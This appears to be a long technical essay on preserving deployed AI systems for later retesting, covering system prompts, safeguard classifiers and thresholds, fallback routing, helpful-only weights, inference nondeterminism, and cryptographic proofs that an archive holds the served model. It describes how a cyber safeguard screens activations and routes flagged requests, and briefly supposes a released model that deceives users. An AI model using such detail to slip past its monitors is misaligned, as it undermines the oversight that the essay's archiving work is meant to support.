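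This public record is only partial. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the pages for current models give one version of the core prompt, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. The published updates do not apply to the API, and Willison notes that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text, the model replied that it had received further instructions on memory, web search, file creation and other features. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits what Anthropic says.

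The custodian should keep the whole prompt for each product and date as the model received it, including anything the software filled in. For example, the Fable 5.1 prompt has a placeholder for the current date and time. If a restored system filled in a date from 2030, the model would receive a prompt that no conversation in 2026 contained.

### Safeguard layers and their thresholds

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic announced together on 1 September 2026, have identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted people and organisations. When Anthropic launched the previous pair in June, it also planned a third version with the same weights for biology researchers, which would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

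Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 differ greatly in what a user can get from them. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic published no cyber results for Fable 5.1 because its safeguards fired consistently on all the tests, and a flagged request normally goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers Fable's performance on such tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. A weights-only archive of Fable 5.1 would therefore let someone measure Mythos 5.1, but not the product the public had.

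The cyber safeguard works in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. If an exchange looks related to cybersecurity, a separate language model examines it, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. The archive needs the probe, the second model and the rule for combining their results. It also needs inference code that gives the probe access to the activations, because a service that returns only text can't run the probe.

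A complete snapshot should also include the classifiers' thresholds. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the system blocks the request if the score reaches the threshold. In June, Anthropic said it had set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously, that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and that it meant to narrow them after launch. Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks them from doing so in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Anthropic also changed one safeguard, on the development of frontier language models, after first publishing the Fable 5 system card, according to the change log in a later edition. A retest of "Fable 5 as deployed" would therefore have to specify a date.

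### Routing between models

Michaelov and colleagues point out that a product may contain more than one language model. A router decides which one answers, and Fable's safeguards work partly as a router. In its tests of the full system, Anthropic sent blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked requests about biology or AI research to Opus 5.

This changes how the product behaves as well as what it can do. When Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations of Fable 5.1 with the fallback on, the product did slightly worse on several measures of good behaviour, because the replacement was sometimes less well aligned. The replacement was also less capable, so its bad answers would have been less useful to an attacker.

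An archive of Fable 5.1 as deployed would therefore have to hold three large models and the rules for choosing between them. The fallback models have safeguards of their own, so the custodian has to decide how much to include. A reasonable minimum is every model that could have written an answer the user saw. The developer should also log which model wrote each answer in its tests, because replacing a fallback model would change the product without changing its name or main weights.

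### Records of the original tests

To compare a new result with an old one, a tester needs the original questions, exact prompts, scoring program and transcripts. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports how several models scored on the same school science questions in two common formats. In the first, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. In the second, the model chooses from a lettered list of answers. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the first format and 72.4% in the second, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. The gap between the two models was therefore about 10 points in the first format and 46 in the second. These are small models from 2023, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the choice of format, but the ARC-AGI-3 results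 show that the test set-up can still have large effects.

A test may also depend on other AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user in Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, so repeating them exactly in 2030 would require Opus 4.6 as well as the model being tested. In Anthropic's version of the ExploitGym hacking test, the model being tested also judges whether its own exploit used the intended vulnerability. A later team might prefer an independent judge, but would then need the old transcripts to find out how much of any difference in results came from changing the judge.

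Developers also revise their tests. Before testing Fable 5.1's resistance to an automated attacker, Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked in its new sandbox, added seven, and upgraded one of its graders to a newer model. It then had to retest three earlier models. It warns that other figures for older models differ from those in previous system cards because of routine updates.

Each result must include a description of the system tested, because a product name is too vague. In the system card's cyber chapter, "Mythos 5.1" means the model with its safeguards off. In the chapter on harmful requests, it means the API without a system prompt. In the test of fallback behaviour, it means the model with every classifier except the cyber ones. The card explains each use, but a table copied from it would not include the explanation.

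Conversations with real users would be valuable evidence too, but most will be deleted. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar or greater capability, Anthropic requires all traffic to be kept for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases.

### Which versions of the weights to keep

Training usually begins with a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version, which answers without refusing. It gives outside evaluators one version with refusal training, one without it, or both. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as the public model, so it is not the helpful-only version.

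The helpful-only version is the most useful one to keep after the public release. When a model refuses a dangerous task, testers can't tell from its low score whether it could have done the task. Later testers could try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, but that might also change the model's abilities, and they would have no original to compare it with. Anthropic used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to test how well the model could run a campaign of political influence. The score fell in the range Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. A better test may exist in a few years, and running it would require the same helpful-only weights, which would also be among the most dangerous files in the archive.

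A complete snapshot includes the base model, which can help show whether later training caused a behavior. If the released model deceives its users but the base model, given suitable prompts, shows no similar tendency, the later training is the most likely cause. A few checkpoints from that training would help narrow down when the tendency appeared. The snapshot should also include early checkpoints that the developer used internally, since one such checkpoint caused the Claude incident of January 2026.

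A snapshot kept for retesting can leave out the optimiser state, the running averages that guide each training update. A developer would need it to resume training exactly where it stopped. With the widely used Adam method, it typically adds eight bytes per weight, four times the size of a file that stores each weight in two bytes.

### A manifest with sizes

A manifest is the list of what an archive contains. The one below is for an invented model with 1.05 trillion parameters, one fallback model and a safeguard layer like Fable's. The sizes of the main weights are calculated from the parameter count (1.05 trillion parameters at two bytes each take 2.1 terabytes). The other sizes are rough guesses, each listed with the assumption behind it.

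| Item | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | 1.05 trillion × 2 bytes | 2.1 TB |
| Helpful-only weights | Same | 2.1 TB |
| Base model weights | Same | 2.1 TB |
| Rounded weights, as served | 1.05 trillion × 1 byte | 1.05 TB |
| Fallback model | 500 billion × 2 bytes | 1.0 TB |
| Test environments | 869 hacking exercises, as in ExploitGym, at 1 GB each | 0.87 TB |
| Test transcripts | 141,000 at 1 MB each | 0.14 TB |
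| Inference software | Container image with all libraries | 50 GB |
| Safeguard model | 20 billion × 2 bytes | 40 GB |
| Scaffold and tools | Code and one sandbox image | 10 GB |
| Tokenizer, architecture file and chat format | | 20 MB |
| System prompts | 100 dated versions at 120 KB | 12 MB |
| Probe, thresholds, settings and routing rules | Text files and small tables, with dates | 5 MB |

The figure of 120 kilobytes for a full prompt comes from *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*, a forum post about a purported leak of a Fable 5 prompt with 22 tool definitions. Nobody has confirmed the leak, so the figure is only a plausible size.

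The total is about 9.5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Weights for the main model and the fallback make up more than four fifths of it. The system prompts, thresholds and settings take up less than 20 megabytes, but they account for many of the differences described above. They are probably also the easiest part to lose, because a developer routinely saves its weights but may overwrite a threshold or a prompt without thinking to keep the old version.

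### What each retest needs

To retest a model as it was deployed, a tester needs the full system from a chosen date: the weights at the precision the developer served, the tokenizer and chat format, the inference code and settings, the full system prompt, the scaffold and tools, the safeguard layer with its thresholds, and the router with its fallback models. If any of these is missing, the tester may still be able to run the system but should describe it as a reconstruction. The base and helpful-only versions aren't needed for this test, because users never had them.

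A retest with later methods needs less of the old product. It requires the weights at their original precision, the tokenizer, the chat format, and an architecture description detailed enough for engineers to write new inference code if the old code no longer runs. The helpful-only version matters most for this kind of retest. Old prompts and safeguards are unnecessary, but the old scaffold is useful as a baseline. Either kind of retest needs the original test records to compare the new score with the old one.

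Some parts of the original system can't be archived. A model with web search in 2026 could reach millions of pages that have since changed or vanished, and an archive can include only the pages that someone saved. Other companies control tools such as booking services and bank APIs, and will change them over time. The custodian can record how these tools responded to particular requests and build an imitation, but the model may make a request that nobody recorded. Anthropic's safeguards also include monitoring and investigation after a conversation has ended. An archive can hold the software that raised an alarm, but it can't reproduce how quickly an investigator in 2026 would have noticed the alarm or whether they would have intervened.

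## When a restored model counts as the same model

If someone restores a 2026 model in 2030 on new chips and software and sends it a prompt from the old test records, the answer will probably differ from the recorded one, even if every file is intact. That difference alone doesn't show that the restoration failed, because the deployed model could also give two different answers to the same prompt on the same afternoon. How similar the old and new outputs must be depends on the purpose of the test.

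### Three standards of sameness

The strictest standard requires the restored model to produce the same text and the same probabilities, down to the last digit, as the original when given the same prompt, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices). This is the right standard for checking that a conversion changed nothing, or for settling whether a model produced a disputed answer.

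A looser standard requires the restored model to have the same probability distribution over outputs. Its answers to the same prompt may differ, but each possible answer must be as likely as it was before. Tests that measure how often a model refuses, cheats or attacks need this standard, and so does resampling of the kind Anthropic used on its security incidents.

The loosest standard is that the restored model gets the same test score as the original, within statistical error. This is enough for following a trend over several years, as METR does with time horizons, but two different models can get the same score. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) compared two copies of one Qwen model, one with weights rounded to about four bits and the other to about eight. Both scored 99.47% on 3,600 word problems in their standard wording. When a problem counted as solved only if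 the model also correctly answered every equivalent rewording, such as 0.75 litres for 3/4 of a litre, the 4-bit copy failed 208 problems and the 8-bit copy failed 234. The scores on the standard wording did not show this gap, though it could be due to chance.

Hosted models generally don't meet the bitwise standard even while they are in service. Michaelov and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer fully deterministic generation, even to API customers who can adjust the sampling settings. It would be odd to require a restored model's outputs to match the original's more closely than the original's own outputs matched across repeated runs.

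### Why the same weights give different answers

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds back to 1,230. Adding a second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. BF16, the two-byte format in which developers commonly run models, keeps between two and three decimal digits, while the four-byte format FP32 keeps about seven.

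These differences rarely matter unless two tokens are nearly tied. At temperature zero, the computer always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so a tiny change can affect the output by reversing the order of the top two. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the two texts differed from that token on.

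Yuan and colleagues ran four small models in twelve configurations, varying the type of GPU (the chip that runs most AI models), the number of GPUs and how many requests ran together. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format. On a set of 500 maths problems, where much of the noise averages out, the standard deviation in BF16 was about one point.

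An answer can also depend on how many other people are using the service. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU programs that multiply matrices split their sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects, for this kind of calculation, the more common explanation given by Yuan and colleagues, that parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order. The same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives identical bits, and the usual calculations behind an answer contain no step where the finishing order matters.

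Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used GPU programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. This change increased the time for a job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42.

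An archive has few users, so it can run one request at a time. This removes most of the variation on a given machine, though perhaps not all. Atta-Duncan ran requests this way, repeating ten prompts on each of five systems. Four systems gave identical bytes every time, but the fifth, Mistral Small 4, changed one answer from 33.79 to 33.7925.

Mixture-of-experts models can turn a rounding difference into a larger one. In these models, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, so different weights process the token. Some serving systems also cap how many tokens an expert takes from each batch, so other users' requests can displace a token. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, but Thinking Machines did not measure how much routing contributed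 to its 80 answers. Fixing the order of addition removed all the variation, so routing added no randomness of its own in that test.

Changing the chip has similar effects. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, multiplied two short lists of numbers whose exact product is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 gave 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S gave 0. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models with greedy decoding on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The models produced different text on at least one pair of chips for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test.

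A model moved to another chip will often fail the bitwise standard and still come very close to the original distribution. In BF16, changing the chip shifted the gap between the top two tokens' log-probabilities by a median of 0.063. That would turn an exact tie between two tokens from 50–50 into about 52–48. With greedy decoding, a shift that small can lead to an entirely different answer, but someone sampling at temperature one would need thousands of draws to notice it.

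Quantization is a more serious change because it alters the weights. Its effects are the same in every run, so averaging over runs doesn't remove them. Ordinary software can also cause differences that look like hardware effects. The Llama 3.2 model in Cooper and colleagues' tests has a prompt template that fills in the current date. When a set of runs went past midnight, results on up to 37.6% of problems appeared to differ between chips, although only the date had changed.

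### When the deployed model was itself faulty

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. None of them involved a change to the weights. A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A faulty setting on servers using Google's TPU chips sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.

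The third fault was a bug in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It occurred only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, and it could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed that workaround while fixing a different rounding problem.

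Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A badly restored model could pass a benchmark for the same reason, so a matching score is poor evidence that the restoration worked. The faults also complicate retesting a model as deployed. Anthropic served Claude on three kinds of hardware (Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs) and aimed for equal quality on all of them, but on 26 August 2025 a user's answer could depend on which server handled the request. A tester who wants to know what users got that week needs to reproduce the faults too. For most other purposes, a tester should restore the system without the faults and record their dates.

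### Testing whether two sets of answers come from one model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for a closely related problem, which is whether a company that hosts an open model really serves the published weights. The tester asks a trusted copy and the hosted model to continue the same 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, about ten times each, at temperature one and for up to 50 tokens. The tester then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

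average match within the trusted sample + average match within the hosted sample − 2 × average match between the samples

If both samples come from the same distribution, answers match across the samples as often as within them, and the result is close to zero. Suppose answers match at 12 positions on average within each sample but at only 10 across them. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. To check whether chance could produce a 4, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 4 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

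In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. A harder version, which compares characters instead of tokens, detected every swap for a different model except swaps within the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time. The test was much worse at distinguishing a two-byte format from full precision, but this is tolerable for an archive because a difference that small seldom matters in a retest.

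Gao and colleagues then audited 31 hosted Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, using a stricter 1% threshold. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the services differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Sarkar, who could not tell which weights his hosting service had run, could have used a test like this while the service still offered the models.

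Differences in the text two models produce only roughly predict differences in their abilities. On one set of programming problems, the measured difference in text explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between models. An archive should therefore choose prompts close to the subject of later tests, because matching continuations of Wikipedia articles are weak evidence of matching hacking ability.

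Nobody can draw new answers from the original model after it is retired, so a sample of its answers has to be saved beforehand. The shuffling procedure works with stored text, and a later method may need less of it. *DiFR* (2025), which covers checking whether a provider ran the model it claims, describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the system being checked. The tester draws about 100 answers from a trusted copy and uses the copy's probabilities to rank the system's answer among them. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly if the two models match. In an archive, the stored answers would come from the deployed model and the restored copy would supply the probabilities. One saved answer to each of several hundred prompts would be useful.

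*DiFR* also notes that both tests compare distributions and ignore the random seed. If a developer saves the seed and the sampling code, outputs can be compared more closely, token by token. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to tool choice, comparing how often two systems pick each tool on a fixed set of task templates. This suits agents because they can describe a step in many ways but have only a few tools to choose from.

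### How many runs a comparison takes

A test that finds no difference may just have been too small to find one. Suppose the original model solved about half of its attempts at a hacking test, and a tester wants to know whether the restored model's success rate is 5 points higher or lower. By convention, the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real difference. The number of independent runs needed on each side is approximately:

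n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the success rate, d is the difference to be detected, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, this gives 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 runs of each model. Detecting a 10-point difference takes a quarter as many, about 390.

The original model's runs are the limiting factor, because nobody can add to them once the model is retired. The table shows the same formula applied to success rates near 50%.

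| Stored runs of the original | Smallest difference detectable with as many new runs | With unlimited new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 31 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 14 points |
| 390 | 10 points | 7 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points | 3.5 points |

This is a serious problem for tests of dangerous capabilities that contain only a few dozen tasks. Even a larger test might have 100 exercises and a danger threshold of 20 successes. If a botched restoration halves the model's true success rate from 20% to 10%, and the original and restored models each attempt every exercise once, the comparison will miss the change about half the time. The tester could then report that the old model was below the threshold, when the faulty restoration had caused the low score.

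A tester who only wants to know whether the restored model does as well as the original on these 100 exercises can repeat them, and 16 attempts at each give 1,600 useful runs. These runs don't measure how either model would do on other exercises. METR already comes close to this number, with about eight runs on each of 228 tasks, or roughly 1,800 in total. Agent tasks can take hours and a lot of computing, so extra runs are probably easiest to collect while the model is still in service and its test environment is already working.

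Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. About 20 runs of each model would be enough to reliably detect the gap between Claude Mythos 5 and its successors in Anthropic's simulated exercise, which was roughly 80% versus 30%.

A tester who wants to claim that two models are the same should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. The claim holds if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With 40 runs of each model and success rates near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 22 percentage points either way, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the models are the same.

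### Emulating old chips or migrating to new ones

Libraries and archives have long had to keep files usable after the machines that could read them are gone, and they do this in two main ways. Emulation keeps the old file and program and runs them on software that imitates the old machine, as people do with games for discontinued consoles. Migration converts the material for current machines, as when an archive turns an old word-processor document into a PDF. Emulation is more faithful, but it is usually slower and requires someone to understand the old machine in detail. Migration is more practical, though each conversion may introduce errors.

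For AI chips, the hard part of emulation is matrix multiplication. NVIDIA GPUs do most of it in special units called tensor cores, and NVIDIA does not fully document how they round. Badash and colleagues inferred this by testing the chips. To find the order of addition, they filled part of a sum with very large numbers that cancel to zero and put very small numbers everywhere else. If the chip adds the large numbers together first, they cancel and the small ones remain. If it adds small numbers to large ones before the large ones cancel, rounding loses some of the small ones. The researchers reconstructed the order by trying different groups. Other tests revealed the rounding rule and the internal precision.

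The resulting software, Hawkeye, runs on an ordinary processor and reproduced every bit of the matrix multiplications tested on three generations of NVIDIA chips, including matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) presents similar software models, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the approach to AMD chips from the MI100 to the MI300X. Earlier, *Modeling Deep Learning Accelerator Enabled GPUs* (2018) added tensor cores to a GPU simulator and checked the simulator against a real NVIDIA card.

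Emulating a whole frontier model would take much more. Hawkeye covers matrix multiplication, so an archive would still need the original GPU programs, which determine how each calculation is divided, and exact versions of the remaining operations. Cooper and colleagues describe it as about ten times slower. None of these projects covers TPUs or Trainium, which also served Claude. Someone also has to make the measurements while working chips still exist. Emulation is most promising for short, important calculations, such as replaying the few tokens at which an agent decided to attack.

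For nearly all other retests, migration is the realistic choice. Engineers load the old weights into new inference code on new chips and accept slightly different rounding. Cooper and colleagues show how to reduce these rounding differences. Their system, ReproFuse, does the main matrix multiplications with standard arithmetic that every compliant chip must perform identically, and it sets the order of addition using only the matrix sizes. These multiplications gave identical bits on all three NVIDIA chips. The final text was also the same on all three chips in eleven of twelve combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, it differed on a single problem, a difference they traced to a part of the model they had not converted.

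It is still unknown whether portable arithmetic gives identical results on chips from different manufacturers, and the models tested had at most eight billion parameters. If it does, a developer could use it to compute reference answers in 2026, and an archive could reproduce them exactly on a 2035 chip. A match would show that the weights and the new code were right, but not that the restored product behaved as the original did, because users in 2026 got answers computed with faster, less precise arithmetic.

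### What to record so that a restoration can be checked

A matching file fingerprint shows that the weights have not changed, but not that new software runs them correctly. To check that, the archive needs examples of what the model did when it was known to be working. The most sensitive examples are stored probabilities for fixed texts. The tester feeds a saved text to the restored model and compares the probability it gives to each next token with the stored value. Because the text is fixed, one early difference can't change all the text that follows, as it would if the tester compared written answers.

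| Record made before retirement | Likely cause if the restored model doesn't match |
|---|---|
| Reference prompts as token numbers, with the date and other placeholders filled in | Wrong tokenizer, chat format or template |
| Probabilities for fixed texts, computed in FP32 | Wrong weights or an error in the new inference code |
| The same probabilities at the precision users got, on each type of chip and at several batch sizes | Wrong rounded weights or a serving fault |
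| Sampled answers and tool choices from the live product | A missing or altered system prompt, filter, router or sampling rule |
| The result of every run of each capability test | A change in ability, if there are enough runs |

The FP32 records allow a much stricter check than records at the served precision. When Cooper and colleagues computed in FP32 with NVIDIA's standard software, changing the chip shifted the gap between the top two tokens by a median of 0.00002 to 0.00004, compared with 0.063 in BF16. A small error in the new code could therefore be lost in BF16 noise but detectable in FP32. Developers should measure the normal variation for their own models and store it with the records. Otherwise, later testers will have to guess how large a mismatch is acceptable.

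None of this takes much space. Recording the 20 most likely tokens and their probabilities at every position in 500 texts of 1,000 tokens each takes 80 megabytes, at eight bytes per entry. The texts should include code, long documents, several languages and requests the model refuses, since a fault may affect only some of them. Only the developer can record most of the items in the table, but outsiders can save sampled answers from any public model before it is withdrawn.

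The developer should also try restoring the model before retiring it, on a different type of chip and with a team that did not build the original service. If something doesn't match, the team can still query the live model to find out why.

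## How to prove that an archive holds the deployed model

A developer can check a restored model against its own records. Outsiders also need to know whether the files and records are genuine, and the developer may have reasons to mislead them. Suppose a company promises in 2026 to keep a model, and investigators ask for it in 2030. The company might hand over a damaged file, admit that it deleted the model, or supply an intact copy of a different, better-behaved model.

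Each of these failures needs its own safeguard. Someone has to show that the file has not changed, that the holder still has it, and that it is the model the company served to users. Cryptographers have good methods for showing the first two. The third is harder to show because the proof has to cover what the company's servers did as well as what its disks contain.

### Showing that a file has not changed

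A cryptographic hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a short code (32 bytes for SHA-256). The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If someone recorded a file's code in 2026, a custodian can recompute it in 2030, and a match shows that the file is the same.

A hash tree can show which part of a 2.1-terabyte weights file is damaged, while an ordinary fingerprint of the file can show only that there is damage. The custodian cuts the file into blocks of, for example, five megabytes, which makes 420,000 blocks, and hashes each one to get a short code. It then hashes the codes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one code, the root, remains. The root serves as the fingerprint of the whole file. A tester can check one block against the root using only that block and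 at most 19 other codes, which total about 600 bytes. The custodian can then replace a damaged block from another copy.

Disks can lose data without warning, so archives recompute their files' fingerprints on a schedule. They should keep the original fingerprints on a separate system, or anyone who altered a file could alter its fingerprint too. At 200 megabytes per second, a plausible speed for a hard drive, reading the 9.5 terabytes in the invented archive described earlier would take about 13 hours. Software can also check a file just before using it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a prototype that blocks a model from loading if its fingerprint is wrong.

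A public fingerprint can reveal the contents of a small file. A model's weights are too numerous to guess, but a safeguard threshold may have only a few hundred plausible values, and an outsider could hash each one until the result matched the fingerprint. The developer can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the file before hashing it.

### Showing that the holder still has the file

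Quoting a file's fingerprint doesn't prove that a developer still has the file, because the developer could have deleted it and kept only the 32-byte fingerprint. The tester needs to ask a question that only someone with the file can answer.

Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, start with a simple method. Before archiving, the tester chooses a secret key and computes a keyed hash, a code that depends on both the key and the file. Years later the tester reveals the key, and the holder must return the same code. Each key works only once, since the holder could save the code and reuse it.

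Juels and Kaliski consider this method too resource-intensive for general use, because the tester must store a code for every future check and the holder must read the whole file each time. These objections are weaker for an archive that holds a few large files and is rarely checked. Thirty annual checks would require about two kilobytes of stored keys and codes, and each check of a 2.1-terabyte file would take about three hours.

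Their main scheme, a proof of retrievability, requires the holder to read much less. The owner prepares the file in four steps:

1. Divide the file into chunks and add error-correcting data, so that a chunk can survive the loss of some of its blocks.
2. Encrypt the result, which makes every block look random.
3. Add sentinels, which are random-looking check blocks computed from a secret key.
4. Shuffle all the blocks into a secret order.

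To run a check, the tester names the positions of some sentinels and the holder returns the blocks at those positions. The holder can't tell sentinels from data, so anyone who deletes a fifth of the file will also delete about a fifth of the sentinels. A few hundred requests would almost certainly reveal the deletion. Three flipped bits would probably go unnoticed, but the error-correcting data would repair them. Each sentinel can be used only once. The prepared file is typically about 15% larger than the original.

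In the same year, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, introduced a method that leaves the file in its original form and allows unlimited checks. The owner computes a tag for each block and stores the tags with the file. The journal version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, defines the tag for block i as:

T_i = (h(W_i) × g^(b_i))^d mod N

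Here b_i is the block read as one large number, W_i is a secret value tied to the block's position, h is a hash function, and g and N are public numbers. Only the owner knows d. For each check, the tester picks random blocks and a random multiplier a_i for each. The holder raises each tag to the power of its multiplier and multiplies the results together.

Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the combined tag contains g raised to the sum of all the a_i × b_i. The holder must also compute a second value from the same sum, using the blocks themselves. The tester cancels d with a matching key, removes the position values and checks that the two results agree. Because the multipliers change each time, the holder cannot keep sums of blocks instead of the blocks. In the journal version's example, a four-gigabyte file needs 128 megabytes of tags, and the holder's reply is 148 bytes.

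If 1% of the blocks are missing, checking 460 random blocks detects the loss about 99% of the time, because the chance that all 460 are intact is 0.99^460, or just under 1%. The number of blocks needed barely depends on the size of the file, so 460 blocks of four kilobytes, less than two megabytes in all, are enough even for a 2.1-terabyte file.

| Share of blocks missing | Chance that 460 random blocks reveal it | Blocks needed for a 99% chance |
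|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 44 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 4.5% | 46,050 |

Repeating a 460-block check every month for a year would raise the chance of detecting a 0.1% loss to 99.6%. Spot checks are unlikely to find a single damaged byte, so a custodian also needs to recompute full fingerprints.

These methods prove little more than possession at the time of the check. A holder can pass every check and still refuse to release the file, as Juels and Kaliski acknowledge. If the stored weights are encrypted, the holder could also pass after losing the decryption key. Juels and Kaliski cite a scheme by Shah and colleagues in which an auditor separately checks that the holder still has the key.

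### The proof-of-retention proposal

A 2026 proposal called "proof of retention" would apply these methods to retired AI models. The developer would register a fingerprint when it archived a model, then regularly post a short proof that it still held the matching file. Anyone could check the proof without learning anything about the weights. Developers could start voluntarily, and a standards body or regulator could adopt the procedure later.

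The proposal is safer against theft than escrow, in which a third party holds a copy, because it creates no extra copy for thieves to target. But the claim that it is strictly safer is wrong, because escrow protects better against loss. If the developer goes bankrupt or deletes its only copy, the next proof will fail, but too late to restore the model.

The proposal also describes the cryptography as mature and off-the-shelf, which is only partly true for this use. Juels and Kaliski, and Ateniese and colleagues, had in mind a customer who does not trust a storage company, so the customer prepares the file and keeps the secret keys. In proof of retention, the developer both owns and stores the file. If it made its own sentinels or tags, it would know the secrets and could answer challenges correctly without the file. An independent party would therefore have to generate the keys and prepare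 the file, probably on the developer's premises.

It is also difficult to let everyone check a proof without revealing anything. In the publicly checkable version of provable data possession, each reply includes a weighted sum of the file's blocks. Someone who could query the same blocks with enough different multipliers could work out their contents by solving simultaneous equations. *Proof of Replication*, a paper from the storage network Filecoin, notes that proofs of retrievability can leak pieces of the file.

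The developer could encrypt the weights, build a hash tree over the encrypted blocks and publish the tree's root. A public lottery could then choose which blocks the developer must reveal. Outsiders would see only encrypted data, and the tester would need no secret key.

None of this shows that the file contains a real model. According to the proposal, a developer could register a file of zeros and faithfully keep it. Doing so would take little storage, because a holder can compress a file of identical blocks to little more than one block, apart from the tags, as Ateniese and colleagues note. More plausibly, a developer could register real weights from the wrong model, such as a version retrained to remove the behaviour that investigators would later ask about. The proposal's remedy is to have a third-party auditor certify the original file, and there are several other ways to link the file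 to the deployed model.

### A fingerprint published on release day

The easiest remedy is for the developer to publish the fingerprint when it releases the model. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI services, the provider does this at deployment, which fixes the reference model without disclosing it. Publishing at release means the developer has to choose a file before it knows what later testers will look for. The fingerprint needs a date that outsiders can trust, so the developer should put it in a public log that nobody can edit without being noticed.

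This assumes that the developer fingerprints the model it actually serves. A dishonest developer could register another model from the start, or swap the served model a week later. It could also register several candidates and in 2030 produce the most flattering one. Requiring one dated entry for each version would prevent this. For a product such as Claude Fable 5.1, the entry would also have to cover the fallback models, prompts and safeguards.

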